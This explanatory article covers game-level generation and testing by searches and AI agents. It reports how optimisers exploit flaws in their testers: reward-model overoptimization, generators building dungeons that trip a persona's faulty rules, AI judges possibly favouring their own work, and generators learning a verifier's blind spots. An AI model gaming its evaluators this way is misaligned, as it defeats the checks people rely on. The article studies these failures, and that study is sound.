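If quality and error both have a variance of 1, half of any score reflects quality, on average. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the highest-scoring of 100 levels scores about 3.5. Its expected quality is about 1.8, and the rest is error. A perfect tester would have found a level with a quality of about 2.5.

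The search is still worthwhile, since a level picked at random has an expected quality of 0. Trying 10,000 levels would raise the winner's score to about 5.4 and its expected quality to 2.7, but the tester would then overrate the winner by 2.7 instead of 1.8. Halving the standard deviation of the tester's errors would also help, raising the expected quality of the best of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2.

New simulated matches can show that a winning design scored well by luck, but retesting doesn't help when the tester has a lasting bias. A tester that overrates levels with many coins will overrate the same level every time.

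### When searching harder makes the result worse

According to the formula, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human opinions would have been expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models on its choices. They then generated up to 60,000 answers and picked the one that a smaller model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and then fell. The researchers concluded that either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or something besides independent error affected the result.

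This can happen when the errors are large and favour bad candidates. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality. Expected quality then falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

The effect of selection also depends on the shape of the error distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous values are rare but far more common than in a normal one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of selected candidates approaches that of randomly picked ones as the required score rises. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the required score.

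A rare bug in the tester can do similar damage. Suppose it adds 100 points to the score of one level in 1,000. A batch of 100 levels has about a 10% chance of including such a level, which lowers the expected quality of the top-scoring level from 1.8 to 1.6. A batch of 10,000 almost certainly includes several, and one of them will score highest, so the expected quality of the top-scoring level falls to about 1.1. Testing 100 times as many levels therefore produces a worse one.

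Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers doubt that these errors are independent of quality.

More human feedback lets developers search further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 choices made by a much larger one. The improvement from searching grew roughly in proportion to

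√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of choices in the training data and K measures how far the search moves from the generator's usual output. For the best of n candidates, K is about log n − 1 when n is large. The number of candidates worth trying therefore grows roughly in proportion to M. If the same law holds for games, a studio that wants to search 100 times as many levels needs about 100 times as much feedback, and searching further without it may make the results worse.

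### Searching for Mario levels

Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, used an artificial player to guide a search for *Super Mario Bros.* levels. They cut one of the original levels into 173 overlapping sections, each 28 tiles wide and 14 high, and trained two neural networks on them. One network learned to generate new sections, and the other learned to distinguish these from the real ones. After training, the first network could turn any list of 32 numbers into a fairly convincing section.

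A search program then looked for lists that produced high-scoring levels. It tried 14 lists at a time, moved towards the ones that did best, and continued for up to 1,000 evaluations. The scores came from an A* player that had won a Mario competition in 2009. If p is the share of the level that this player completed and J is the number of times it jumped, the score for a challenging level was equivalent to

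- p, if the player didn't finish
- 1 + J, if it did.

Volz and colleagues assumed that levels with more jumps are harder. The search found levels with more and more jumps, but it also kept producing impossible ones. They suspect that a small change to the 32 numbers can turn one kind of level into the other.

They also searched for easy levels, using a score equivalent to

- p − 60, if the player didn't finish
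- 1 − J, if it did.

Without the 60, a level that trapped the player at the start would score 0, as good as a level with one jump and better than any level with more. The researchers chose 60 after preliminary experiments, to discourage levels in which a trapped player jumps over and over. One of the best results was a level that required a single jump over an enemy.

The A* player's own limits affect which levels count as playable. *Mario Level Generation From Mechanics Using Scene Stitching* (2020) reports that the player could win only 52% of the original game's levels, even with the castle and underwater levels excluded, although Volz and colleagues call it superhuman. It won almost every time on levels that a program had evolved to match the mechanics used in recorded playthroughs. Judged by its win rate, the evolved levels are far more playable than Nintendo's, even though people have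 been completing Nintendo's levels since the 1980s.

### Different personas produce different levels

The choice of artificial player also affects what the levels contain. Liapis, Holmgård and colleagues, in *Procedural Personas as Critics for Dungeon Generation*, used the Monster Killer and Treasure Collector personas to score dungeons for the original *MiniDungeons*. Every dungeon had eight monsters, seven treasures and four potions, so the generator could change only the layout. A simpler persona first checked that it could reach the exit even if every monster did the maximum damage. The Treasure Collector then played the dungeon ten times, scoring each playthrough as

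(T + 0.5 × E) / 7.5,

where T is the number of treasures collected, and E is 1 if the hero reached the exit and 0 otherwise. The Monster Killer used the same formula with monsters in place of treasures.

The dungeons with the highest average scores suited their personas almost too well. The Treasure Collector got all seven treasures every time and never died, because the generator had left most of the treasure unguarded. Liapis and colleagues thought these dungeons offered players little of interest, so they also tried rewarding dungeons where the score varied most between playthroughs, which they took as a sign of risky decisions.

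| Persona | What the generator maximised | Monsters killed | Treasures collected | Playthroughs ending in death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Killer | Average score | 7.9 | 2.9 | 43% |
| Monster Killer | Variation in score | 6.2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Treasure Collector | Average score | 2.7 | 7.0 | 0% |
| Treasure Collector | Variation in score | 3.3 | 4.6 | 17% |

In *Generating Game Levels of Diverse Behaviour Engagement*, Zhang, Bai and Liu (2022) added three personas to the Mario system: a Runner, a Killer of monsters and a Collector of coins. When the score counted jumps, levels generated with the Collector averaged 4.6 coins, compared with 0.5 for the Runner. When the score counted all events, such as landing, collecting a coin or stomping on a monster, the Killer's levels had the most monsters. The Collector triggered about 23 events in levels made for it, compared with 14 in levels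 made for the Runner.

Fernandes, Jørgensen and Poldervaart (2021), in *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution*, found a similar effect in a game about defending a base from skeletons. One of their scores rewarded close calls by rising as the base's remaining health fell, but a destroyed base got the lowest score. The levels suited the persona that had scored them, but were not better for every persona.

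These comparisons used artificial players. Zhang and colleagues left human tests for later, so it is unclear whether a person who likes collecting coins would prefer the Collector's levels.

### Scores that rose for the wrong reason

Rewarding variation made the dungeons more dangerous, but the easiest way to vary the Monster Killer's score was to kill it early. The generator did this by putting potions behind several monsters.

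The Treasure Collector's dungeons exploited a flaw in the persona. In one, the hero could have fought two monsters to reach six unguarded treasures. Instead it went for a single treasure in a corner full of monsters, and often died. The persona considered only the closest treasure and the closest unguarded one. Its rules had worked in the ten dungeons the researchers used to develop it, which rarely had so many monsters in one corner. The search found a layout where the rules failed, and the failures raised the score.

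Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme case. One of their scores rewarded levels in which events happened in widely spread positions. The search produced a level with nothing but ground. The Collector had no coins to collect, but it still jumped occasionally, and these jumps raised the score.

The generators had no information about their testers' weaknesses apart from the scores. Search found the weaknesses because they paid off.

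A fault can also survive because the score doesn't penalise it. Some of the high-scoring Mario levels contained broken pipes, which neither helped nor hurt their scores. The unused dice in GAVEL's board games are a similar case. Todd and colleagues couldn't easily penalise unused rules, because the Ludii system doesn't show which rules a match has used. They also worried that a penalty might eliminate games that would have led to better ones.

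In all these cases, the researchers learned about the problem from something other than the score, such as the death rate or a picture of the level, and could then add a rule against it. After preliminary experiments, Liapis and colleagues required the simpler persona to explore at least 12 tiles, so that the generator couldn't put the entrance next to the exit. But a rule like this stops only a fault that somebody has noticed. This is one reason some newer systems include a held-out judge, whose verdicts the generator never receives.

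### Training the tester and the generator together

In the examples so far, the tester stayed the same while the generator improved. *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (Bontrager and Togelius, 2020) describes Generative Playing Networks, a system that trains the generator and tester together. The game closely resembled the key-and-door example, with monsters added.

The agent received 1 for winning a level and −1 for losing it, and learned to estimate its average result, U, from the starting position. The generator was optimised to minimise U², and could calculate how each change to a level would affect the estimate because it had access to the agent's neural network. A U of 0 means that the agent wins half the time, so the ideal level was one that the agent, at that stage of its training, had an even chance of winning.

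Bontrager and Togelius found that the levels got easier during training. They had expected harder levels, because the agent would improve until it won more than half the time, and the generator would then have to challenge it again. The early levels were complicated and impossible, the next were simple and possible, and the last were very easy. Most of the sample levels had open floors and no monsters. The agent's average result still settled near 0, which was exactly the right difficulty by the system's own measure. The researchers concluded that the agent had never learned to play well in general, since a better agent would have won these levels quickly and forced the generator to make harder ones.

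The agent also got worse at recognising broken levels. A level with no hero, key or door wouldn't load and counted as an immediate loss, so its correct value was −1. Early in training, the agent's estimates were close to this, but they rose as the generator produced fewer broken levels. Bontrager and Togelius think the agent was probably forgetting what it no longer saw. If so, the generator could return to an old fault and get a better score for it than before. Developers could guard against this by regularly giving the agent known broken levels.

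### Levels that a strong player solves and a weaker one fails

Another way to get challenging levels is to reward the generator whenever the player fails. Researchers call this minimax training, and its weakness is that an impossible level gives the generator a perfect score. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a minimax generator that built mazes whose goals the player couldn't reach. Another generator controlled the forces on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the researchers relaxed the limits on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

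Dennis and colleagues avoided this by adding a second player. Their method, PAIRED, trains a generator and two players, called the protagonist and the antagonist. All three learn from a quantity called regret:

regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward.

The generator and the antagonist are trained to increase regret, while the protagonist is trained to reduce it. Suppose a player gets 1 for completing a level and 0 for failing. If the antagonist completes a level 90% of the time and the protagonist 20%, the average regret is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If a level's key is locked behind the door it opens, both players get 0, so the regret is 0 and the generator gains nothing. An empty corridor also has a regret of 0, because both players always complete it.

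If players earn more for finishing quickly, the generator does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve such levels, the generator has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on mazes designed by a person. The protagonists solved one maze, called Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another in 18%. After minimax training, the figures were 10% and 0%, and players trained on random levels solved neither maze.

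Other researchers score finished levels and games by the difference in performance between a stronger and a weaker player. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Mario levels that a persona could complete but that a version searching only half as far ahead could not. The generator met this goal largely with wide gaps. In levels made for the Runner persona, the widest gap averaged nearly nine tiles, compared with 1.5 when the score counted jumps. The score therefore rewards one kind of planning, and doesn't show that the levels need any other skill. *Ludax* (2025) scores board games by how often a tree-search player beats one that runs half as many simulations per move. A game that can be won with a simple trick is less likely to score highly on this measure than in a comparison with random play, because both tree-search players may find the trick.

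Luck can inflate the PAIRED estimate of regret because, in practice, the researchers subtract the protagonist's average reward over several attempts from the antagonist's best. In the earlier example of the door whose secret code keeps changing, suppose each player has a 10% chance of guessing the code on each attempt. If each makes ten attempts, the antagonist has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret averages 0.55 even though the players are equally good.

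Regret also depends on the antagonist being good enough. If neither player can complete a difficult level, its regret is 0, the same as for an impossible one.

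## How well do AI agents test games written by AI?

A studio that expects to add levels to a game for years can justify building a search program or training an artificial player for it. This is rarely practical when a language model writes a new game from a short prompt, because each game has its own rules, controls and screen layout. *ScriptDoctor* avoided this problem by having the model write every game in PuzzleScript. For games written in ordinary code, researchers now use GUI agents as testers. These are models that look at the screen and send clicks and key presses, as a person would, so they can at least attempt any game that a person can play.

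AI-written games need to be played because they can be badly broken without crashing. *PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of *Flappy Bird*, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. GPT-4o-mini's code ran without errors, but the bird flew straight through the pipes and the game never ended. *PlayCoder* also tested how well ten models could write missing functions for 43 existing applications, some of them games. With three attempts at each function, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced Python code that ran in 18.6% of cases. The code both ran and behaved correctly when an agent used the application in only 9.9% of cases. Current models are much stronger, but their code can still run without errors and behave incorrectly.

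### How an agent tests a build

*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, published in May 2026, describes a system called Play2Code, in which one agent writes a browser game and another tests it. The generator also writes a short guide to the controls, the objective and how to win. The tester receives this guide and pictures of the screen, but it can't read the code or the browser's error messages. It then works through five steps:

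1. It looks at the opening screen, and waits a little if it can't tell whether the game is loading or frozen.
2. It starts the game by clicking a button or pressing the key that the guide mentions.
3. It plays towards the objective, checking whether the game responds as the guide says it should.
4. It writes a report that covers how far it got, how confident it is, which faults it found, how serious they are and what the generator should fix.
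5. It saves anything that might help it test other games.

Some instructions are meant to prevent hasty verdicts. The tester must hold movement keys down long enough to see the character move, and in a platform game it must try at least two approaches before reporting that the way is blocked.

Suppose the generator turned the key-and-door level into a browser game but didn't connect the key to the door. The tester would walk onto the key, see it disappear, and find the door still shut. After trying again, it might report that the key doesn't open the door and suggest checking the code that runs when the player picks the key up. The generator treats this as advice, decides which changes to make, and sends back a new build. The process stops after five rounds, or earlier if the tester is highly confident that it has finished the game or reached an ending.

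### What playing adds

The PlaytestArena benchmark was built to measure whether this helps. It has prompts for 200 browser games in eight genres, and rubrics with 1,548 criteria in total. A held-out judge, an agent running GPT-5.5, plays each finished game and marks every criterion as a pass or a fail. Neither the generator nor the tester receives the rubric.

The researchers compared Play2Code with a single attempt at writing the game, and with OpenGame, an existing system that rebuilds and inspects a game until it compiles and runs steadily. These are the percentages of criteria that the games passed:

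| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 31.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| OpenGame | 55.7 | 55.3 | 45.5 | 52.2 |
| Play2Code | 72.3 | 71.1 | 56.9 | 66.8 |

The 14.6-point gap between the last two rows doesn't come from playtesting alone, because Play2Code also keeps a memory of earlier rounds and earlier games. Another experiment, using GPT-5.4, separates the two better. When the researchers kept the memory but replaced the tester by having the generator reread its own code for faults, the score fell from 72.3 to 58.7. When they kept the tester and removed the memory, it fell only to 64.1. Playtesting therefore contributed more than memory, and found faults that the generator missed in its own code. In a sample of the tasks, Play2Code cost about $17 per game, compared with $12 for OpenGame and $5 for a single attempt.

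In a later study, *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), games also improved over several rounds of testing and revision. The study asked AI agents to add new material to 14 existing games, based on references such as novels, photographs and film clips. After three rounds in which a critic reviewed replays and the agent revised its work, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score rose from 59.2 to 69.7 out of 100. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, gained less than one point after the first round but a total of 14.8 after three. However, the agents also got up to an hour of extra working time in each round, along with lessons saved from other tasks, and the study doesn't separate their effects from that of the criticism.

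### Does the judge agree with people?

To check the judge's scores in PlaytestArena, three people played games from all 200 tasks and marked the same criteria as the judge, without knowing which method had made each game or what the judge had decided. Like the judge, they had ten minutes per game. The judge and the human markers agreed on 87.9% of criteria, and the human markers agreed with each other on 91.4%.

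Some of this agreement would happen by luck, since two markers who both pass most criteria will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This measure of agreement is 0 when markers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judge and a person agreed 87.9% of the time, and the published figures imply that chance would produce about 64% agreement, so the score is (0.879 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.66. Two people scored 0.68, so on this measure the judge agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other.

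The choice of judge also had little effect on how the three methods compared. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the games that GPT-5.4 had made, and both ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-5.5 did. Play2Code's games scored 70.8% with Claude Opus 4.8, 75.4% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.3% with GPT-5.5.

Wu and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. A program first checks that the original game still works. The judge then examines a replay of moves that the developer agent submitted to demonstrate its work. It then plays the game itself for up to 40 actions, first without the developer's directions and then with them. Each criterion gets one score from the replay and another from the independent play. If the two scores differ, another call to the model resolves the difference.

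One task shows why independent play might matter. In a game based on *The Little Prince*, the player should be unable to leave the king's world until the king gives an order the player can obey. The game earns full marks on this criterion if every early attempt to leave fails, and half marks if it stops the first attempt but the player can get out by trying again or going another way. A developer's demonstration could easily show only the first failed attempt.

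To check the procedure, two people scored 40 submissions using the same rubrics. The table shows how closely the judge's scores matched theirs when it was given different kinds of evidence. Scores range from 0 to 100, and bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, so a negative number means the judge was stricter.

| Evidence | Correlation with people | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
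| Data on the game's state | 0.74 | 17.3 | −14.1 |
| Screenshots of the replay | 0.85 | 10.7 | −7.3 |
| State data and screenshots | 0.87 | 9.8 | −4.5 |
| Full procedure, with independent play | 0.87 | 8.8 | −1.4 |

The last step brought the scores closer to the human ones on average but didn't raise the correlation, which ignores any constant difference. Playing the game seems to have made the judge less harsh overall without making it better at telling good submissions from bad ones. It may have been harsher before because any criterion it can't test scores zero, so a judge with little evidence will mark working features as missing. But the full procedure also adds the call that settles disagreements, and the study doesn't show how much each addition helped.

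The value of independent play therefore depends on what the developer needs. A full evaluation costs about $0.56 and takes 13 minutes, while the replay alone costs about $0.20 and takes six. The replay is probably enough to rank several submissions. But if a game must score at least 70 to be released, a judge that is 4.5 points too strict will reject some games that should pass.

Wu and colleagues also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its model family's work higher than people do. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rescored the 40 submissions, and the researchers found no statistically clear preference. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own submissions an average of 56.4, while people gave them 41.9. But Gemini gave the same submissions 56.2, so the high scores weren't specific to the model that made them. With 40 submissions divided among six models,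 the test could have missed a modest preference.

Unlike the people who scored games in PlaytestArena, the two annotators in this study worked from saved evidence of play instead of playing the games. If the judge never opened a certain door, the annotators couldn't know what was behind it. The correlation of 0.87 therefore shows that the judge interprets evidence much as people do, but not that it collected the right evidence.

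### What the rubric and the guide leave out

The experts who wrote PlaytestArena's rubrics could include only behaviour that a tester can observe on the screen. They could write "the spawn rate increases each wave" but not "the difficulty curve feels right". This restriction makes the verdicts easier to check and helps explain why people agreed so often. However, a score of 66.8% does not directly measure whether the games are enjoyable. A game that doubles the number of enemies every wave would meet the spawn-rate criterion even if it quickly became impossible to survive.

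The comments from Play2Code's tester depend heavily on which model it uses. GPT-5.4 mostly reported broken functions and unresponsive controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar amount of attention to matters such as pacing and difficulty, and nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance. The study didn't test whether players shared these opinions. A generator could spend several rounds improving a game's colours because Kimi was its tester.

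Another weakness is that the tester learns how the game should work from a guide that the generator wrote. Suppose the prompt asks for a locked door, but the generator overlooks the lock and writes a guide that tells the player to walk through the door to the exit. The tester follows the guide to the exit and reports that everything works. It is instructed to check the guide by playing, which would expose a difference between the guide and the game, but here both omit the lock. PlaytestArena's judge would notice the omission because it receives the original prompt and the rubric, but by then the generator has stopped making changes.

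In the main experiments, the tester and the generator ran on the same model. The researchers did not try pairing different models, so their results don't show whether a tester running on a different model would have found more faults.

Some evidence suggests that the tester accepted games too easily. It ended the process before the fifth round in 93.5% of tasks, but the final games failed about a third of their criteria on average. Even allowing for some mistakes by the judge, the tester must have accepted many games that lacked things the prompt had asked for. A tester can miss such gaps because finishing a game is much easier than checking everything in it.

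### A broken game or a clumsy tester?

If a GUI agent fails to cross a gap in a platform game, the gap may be too wide, or the agent may have jumped too late. A person watching could often tell which, but the agent's report may not make this clear.

PlaytestArena examined 50 play sessions to see how common this problem was. It counted a session as sound if the agent understood the objective, interacted with the game sensibly and didn't get stuck because it misunderstood how to play. Of the 50 sessions, 46 were sound. The 95% confidence interval for the share of sound sessions is about 81% to 97%, so the true rate of unsound sessions could be between one in 30 and one in five.

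In one of the failures, the agent overlooked a small, faint button that a person could see and use, and concluded that the game wouldn't start. Such a mistake could lead an agent to fail a working game on nearly every criterion. Other cases were impossible to settle. In one platform game, the agent understood what to do and made reasonable jumps, but it couldn't tell whether it kept failing because the game demanded perfect timing or because its own reactions were slow. An agent can also play sensibly and still give wrong verdicts because it misreads what happened.

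How often this confusion arises depends on how well the agents play. Before building PlaytestArena, the researchers tested three models and three people on 118 levels from 20 simple browser games. GPT-5.4 completed 82% of the levels within 20 attempts, compared with 92% for people. Within five attempts, the figures were 67% and 83%. The gap was widest in platform games, where GPT-5.4 completed 64% of levels within ten attempts and people completed 87%.

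The researchers left action and shooting games out of this test because a model's slow responses would have made the results hard to interpret. PlaytestArena includes both genres. With GPT-5.4 as the generator, shooting games scored lowest of the eight genres under all three methods. Shooting games may be harder to write or harder for the judge to play, and the scores don't show which.

Weaker models struggle much more with unfamiliar games. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, on 5,734 games by independent developers. Each game paused while the model chose its next move, so slower models were not at a disadvantage. Models played both with and without a record of their recent moves. Without the record, the best model at least raised its score or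 reached a new area in only 19.5% of runs on games from itch.io, and in 37.0% on a smaller set of games written in Python.

Letting the models act nine times as often in the Python games raised their average progress only from 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale of 0 to 4. They often failed for more basic reasons. In one game, a model kept pressing D to move, although the instructions said to use the arrow keys and D had no effect. The study doesn't include the strongest commercial models, which would probably do better. Still, a cheap open-weight tester that never gets beyond the first room provides little information about the rest of the game.

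Comparing individual verdicts with human ones measures a tester's mistakes more directly. Peng and colleagues asked three experienced software engineers to check 100 applications that their agent had passed and 100 that it had failed. They report a false-negative rate of 16% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their agreement statistics are consistent with 21 wrong verdicts out of 200. If a "positive" is a pass, 16 of the 100 applications the agent failed actually worked, an error that wastes a programmer's time, and only 5 of the 100 it passed were broken. If a "positive" is a detected fault, 16 of the 100 it passed were broken, an error that lets faults reach players.

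The generator can reduce the confusion by submitting a recorded playthrough, as Wu and colleagues have it do. If the recording reaches the goal when replayed in a fresh copy of the game, it shows that the goal can be reached, even if the tester fails to reach it. The method works less well for games with random events, where the same key presses may produce a different result.

### Reaching every ending

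Even a tester that always finishes the game can miss most of it. *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies quests that can end in several ways. A smoke test is a quick check that new material basically works before thorough testing. For these quests, that means reaching each ending at least once.

The EndWeaver system first uses a language model to list different ways to complete a quest. In a cooking game that asks for a dish containing tomato, the list might include an onion and tomato salad and a lettuce and tomato salad. The model breaks each plan into simple tasks, such as picking up a tomato or chopping an onion, and writes code that turns each task into key presses. As the system plays, it records every state it reaches and the action that led there. It then merges identical states and removes loops, leaving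 a set of short routes to the endings.

One of the methods compared with EndWeaver was an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Minecraft*, this agent completed quests in 43.7% of runs, with 89.9% of its successes reaching the easiest of three endings and 2.7% reaching the hardest. EndWeaver, using GPT-4o, completed every quest, and its successes were split fairly evenly between the endings (37.0%, 34.3% and 28.7%). It needed 1,413 steps of play, compared with about 335,000 for the trained agent, though this doesn't account for running the language model.

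An experiment in the cooking game shows that the improvement came from asking for different plans. Without that stage, GPT-4o still completed every quest, but it always reached the easiest ending. The completion rate was 100% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that rate would miss the difference.

EndWeaver has an easier job than a tester that works from the screen, since it receives a written description of the game's state and can use information from the developers. It did less well in a real-time strategy game, where the situation changes too quickly for a plan made in advance. There it completed 81.2% of runs, and only 6.4% of those reached the hardest ending. It also relies on a clear description of the quest and may never look for a second ending if the description doesn't suggest one. The researchers wrote the quests themselves and didn't deliberately break any, so the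 results show how much of a quest EndWeaver can reach, but not how many faults it would find.

### What human testers still find

Play2Code also replaced its GUI agent with people to see whether better testing would lead to better games. Five computer science students tested 50 of the games. Each student played every build of their assigned games and wrote a free-form report for the generator, without seeing the rubric. The games improved more with human testers in every round. The difference was small at first and grew in later rounds, when the students kept noticing subtle faults in how the games responded to the player.

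The comparison wasn't entirely even. The students received the original prompt, while the agent had only the generator's guide, so some of the students' advantage may have come from knowing what the game was supposed to be. But the agent could use lessons from earlier games, and the students entered nothing into the system's memory. The 50 games were those that had improved moderately with the GUI agent, so the difference may not be the same size for the other 150.

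In one of the longer projects by Wu and colleagues, the user caught some of the faults. An agent built the garden from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* in *Minecraft*, over six versions and 28 rounds of criticism by another agent. The critic found many real problems, including an undecorated archway and a "round" gate that was diamond-shaped. But after watching a video tour of a later version, the user asked why some of the characters were hanging in the air and pointed out that one was holding her hoe the wrong way.

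## Do a generator and its tester make the same mistakes?

Suppose a prompt asks for a level in which the player "uses a key to open each door", and the designer means that a key works only once. A language model builds a level with two locked doors and a single key that opens both. An AI tester opens both doors, reaches the exit and approves the level. The tester has all the evidence it needs to reject the level, but it misreads the prompt in the same way as the generator.

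This is a shared blind spot, a kind of defect that the generator tends to produce and the tester tends to miss, for a common reason. To work out how many defective games get through, a developer needs the probability that the tester approves a game, given that the game is defective:

P(defective and approved) = P(defective) × P(approved | defective).

The last term is the tester's miss rate. Suppose 20% of a generator's games are defective. If the tester misses 20% of the defective games, 4% of all games are defective and get through. If it misses 70%, that share rises to 14%. Assuming the tester approves every sound game, about one in 21 approved games would be defective in the first case, and about one in seven in the second.

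The same tester might catch most of the bugs that people plant in a game but few of the bugs that the generator makes. Han (2026) therefore argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that developers must measure the tester's miss rate on the generator's own errors.

Han also calculates what happens when a developer runs several checks and keeps only the answers that pass them all. In one example, half the answers are wrong and a single check misses 30% of the errors on average. If the checks were independent, only about 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, because the errors that survive the early checks are mostly the ones these checkers tend to miss. Errors that the checkers can never detect will survive any number of checks, so if the tester can't detect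 one in ten of the defects in the games above, at least 2% of all the games will be defective and approved.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the problem can grow if the generator learns from approved work. Suppose half the defective games have the reusable key, which the tester misses 90% of the time, and the other half have an unreachable exit, which it misses 10% of the time. Then 90% of the defective games it approves will have the reusable key. A generator trained on the approved games would learn to avoid unreachable exits, but also that keys work more than once.

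### Where a shared blind spot comes from

The generator and tester may have learned the same thing in training. If both were trained on text about many games in which the player keeps a key after using it, both may predict that the key in this game works the same way.

The prompt may also be ambiguous. "Uses a key" can mean that the key disappears or that it doesn't, and two models (or two people) with nothing else in common could both choose the wrong meaning.

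Finally, the generator's work may mislead the tester, as the guide can in Play2Code. Reading the code carries a similar risk. If the code leaves the key in the player's inventory, the tester may conclude that the key is supposed to stay there.

These causes need different remedies. A tester from another company might not share a mistaken expectation learned in training, but it would still have to guess what an ambiguous prompt means. A fresh copy of the generator's model, given only the prompt, wouldn't be influenced by the finished game, but it would have the same training.

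### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced a similar question decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently of one another. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared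 the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

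The common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates doesn't explain them. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and 0 degrees if it is at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

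Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people with different backgrounds make the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, because other researchers had already used an earlier version and exposed its ambiguities. If they are right about the harder parts, a tester could have nothing in common with the generator and still miss some of its faults.

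### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million tests that followed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

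The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. This circle can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0.1) and (4, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 20. Programs in all three languages contained this mistake, as did programs from several agent systems.

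Using a different agent system reduced the overlap only slightly. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least one test, the two programs failed exactly the same tests in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) and in 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

Even so, voting reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs and counted a group as failing a test when at least two of its programs failed it. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests, while groups of three failed 131.

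Voting can help even when failures are strongly correlated, because it removes mistakes that only one program makes. The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail the same 419 tests, probably because of the circle mistake. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 (31.3%) contain at least two of these programs and therefore fail all 419 tests. The average is then 131 failures per group (0.313 × 419), almost exactly the published figure.

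On the same reading, the shared fault accounted for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and voting reduced this only to 131. The other 230 came almost entirely from faults in individual programs, and voting removed nearly all of these failures. Most of the 230 came from a single program that failed 10,469 tests.

These figures also show that a program can be much more likely to fail a test if another program has failed it. The average program fails only 0.04% of the tests. But if one of the 18 programs fails one of the 419 tests, another program chosen at random has a 17 in 47 chance (36%) of failing it too. Similarly, a second model would be useful for finding a careless mistake only the generator made, such as a key that isn't connected to its door, but much less useful for finding a mistake that many models make.

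One smaller group of failures did come from an ambiguous specification. It allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave different results after rounding. The circle mistake, however, is wrong under any reading of the specification.

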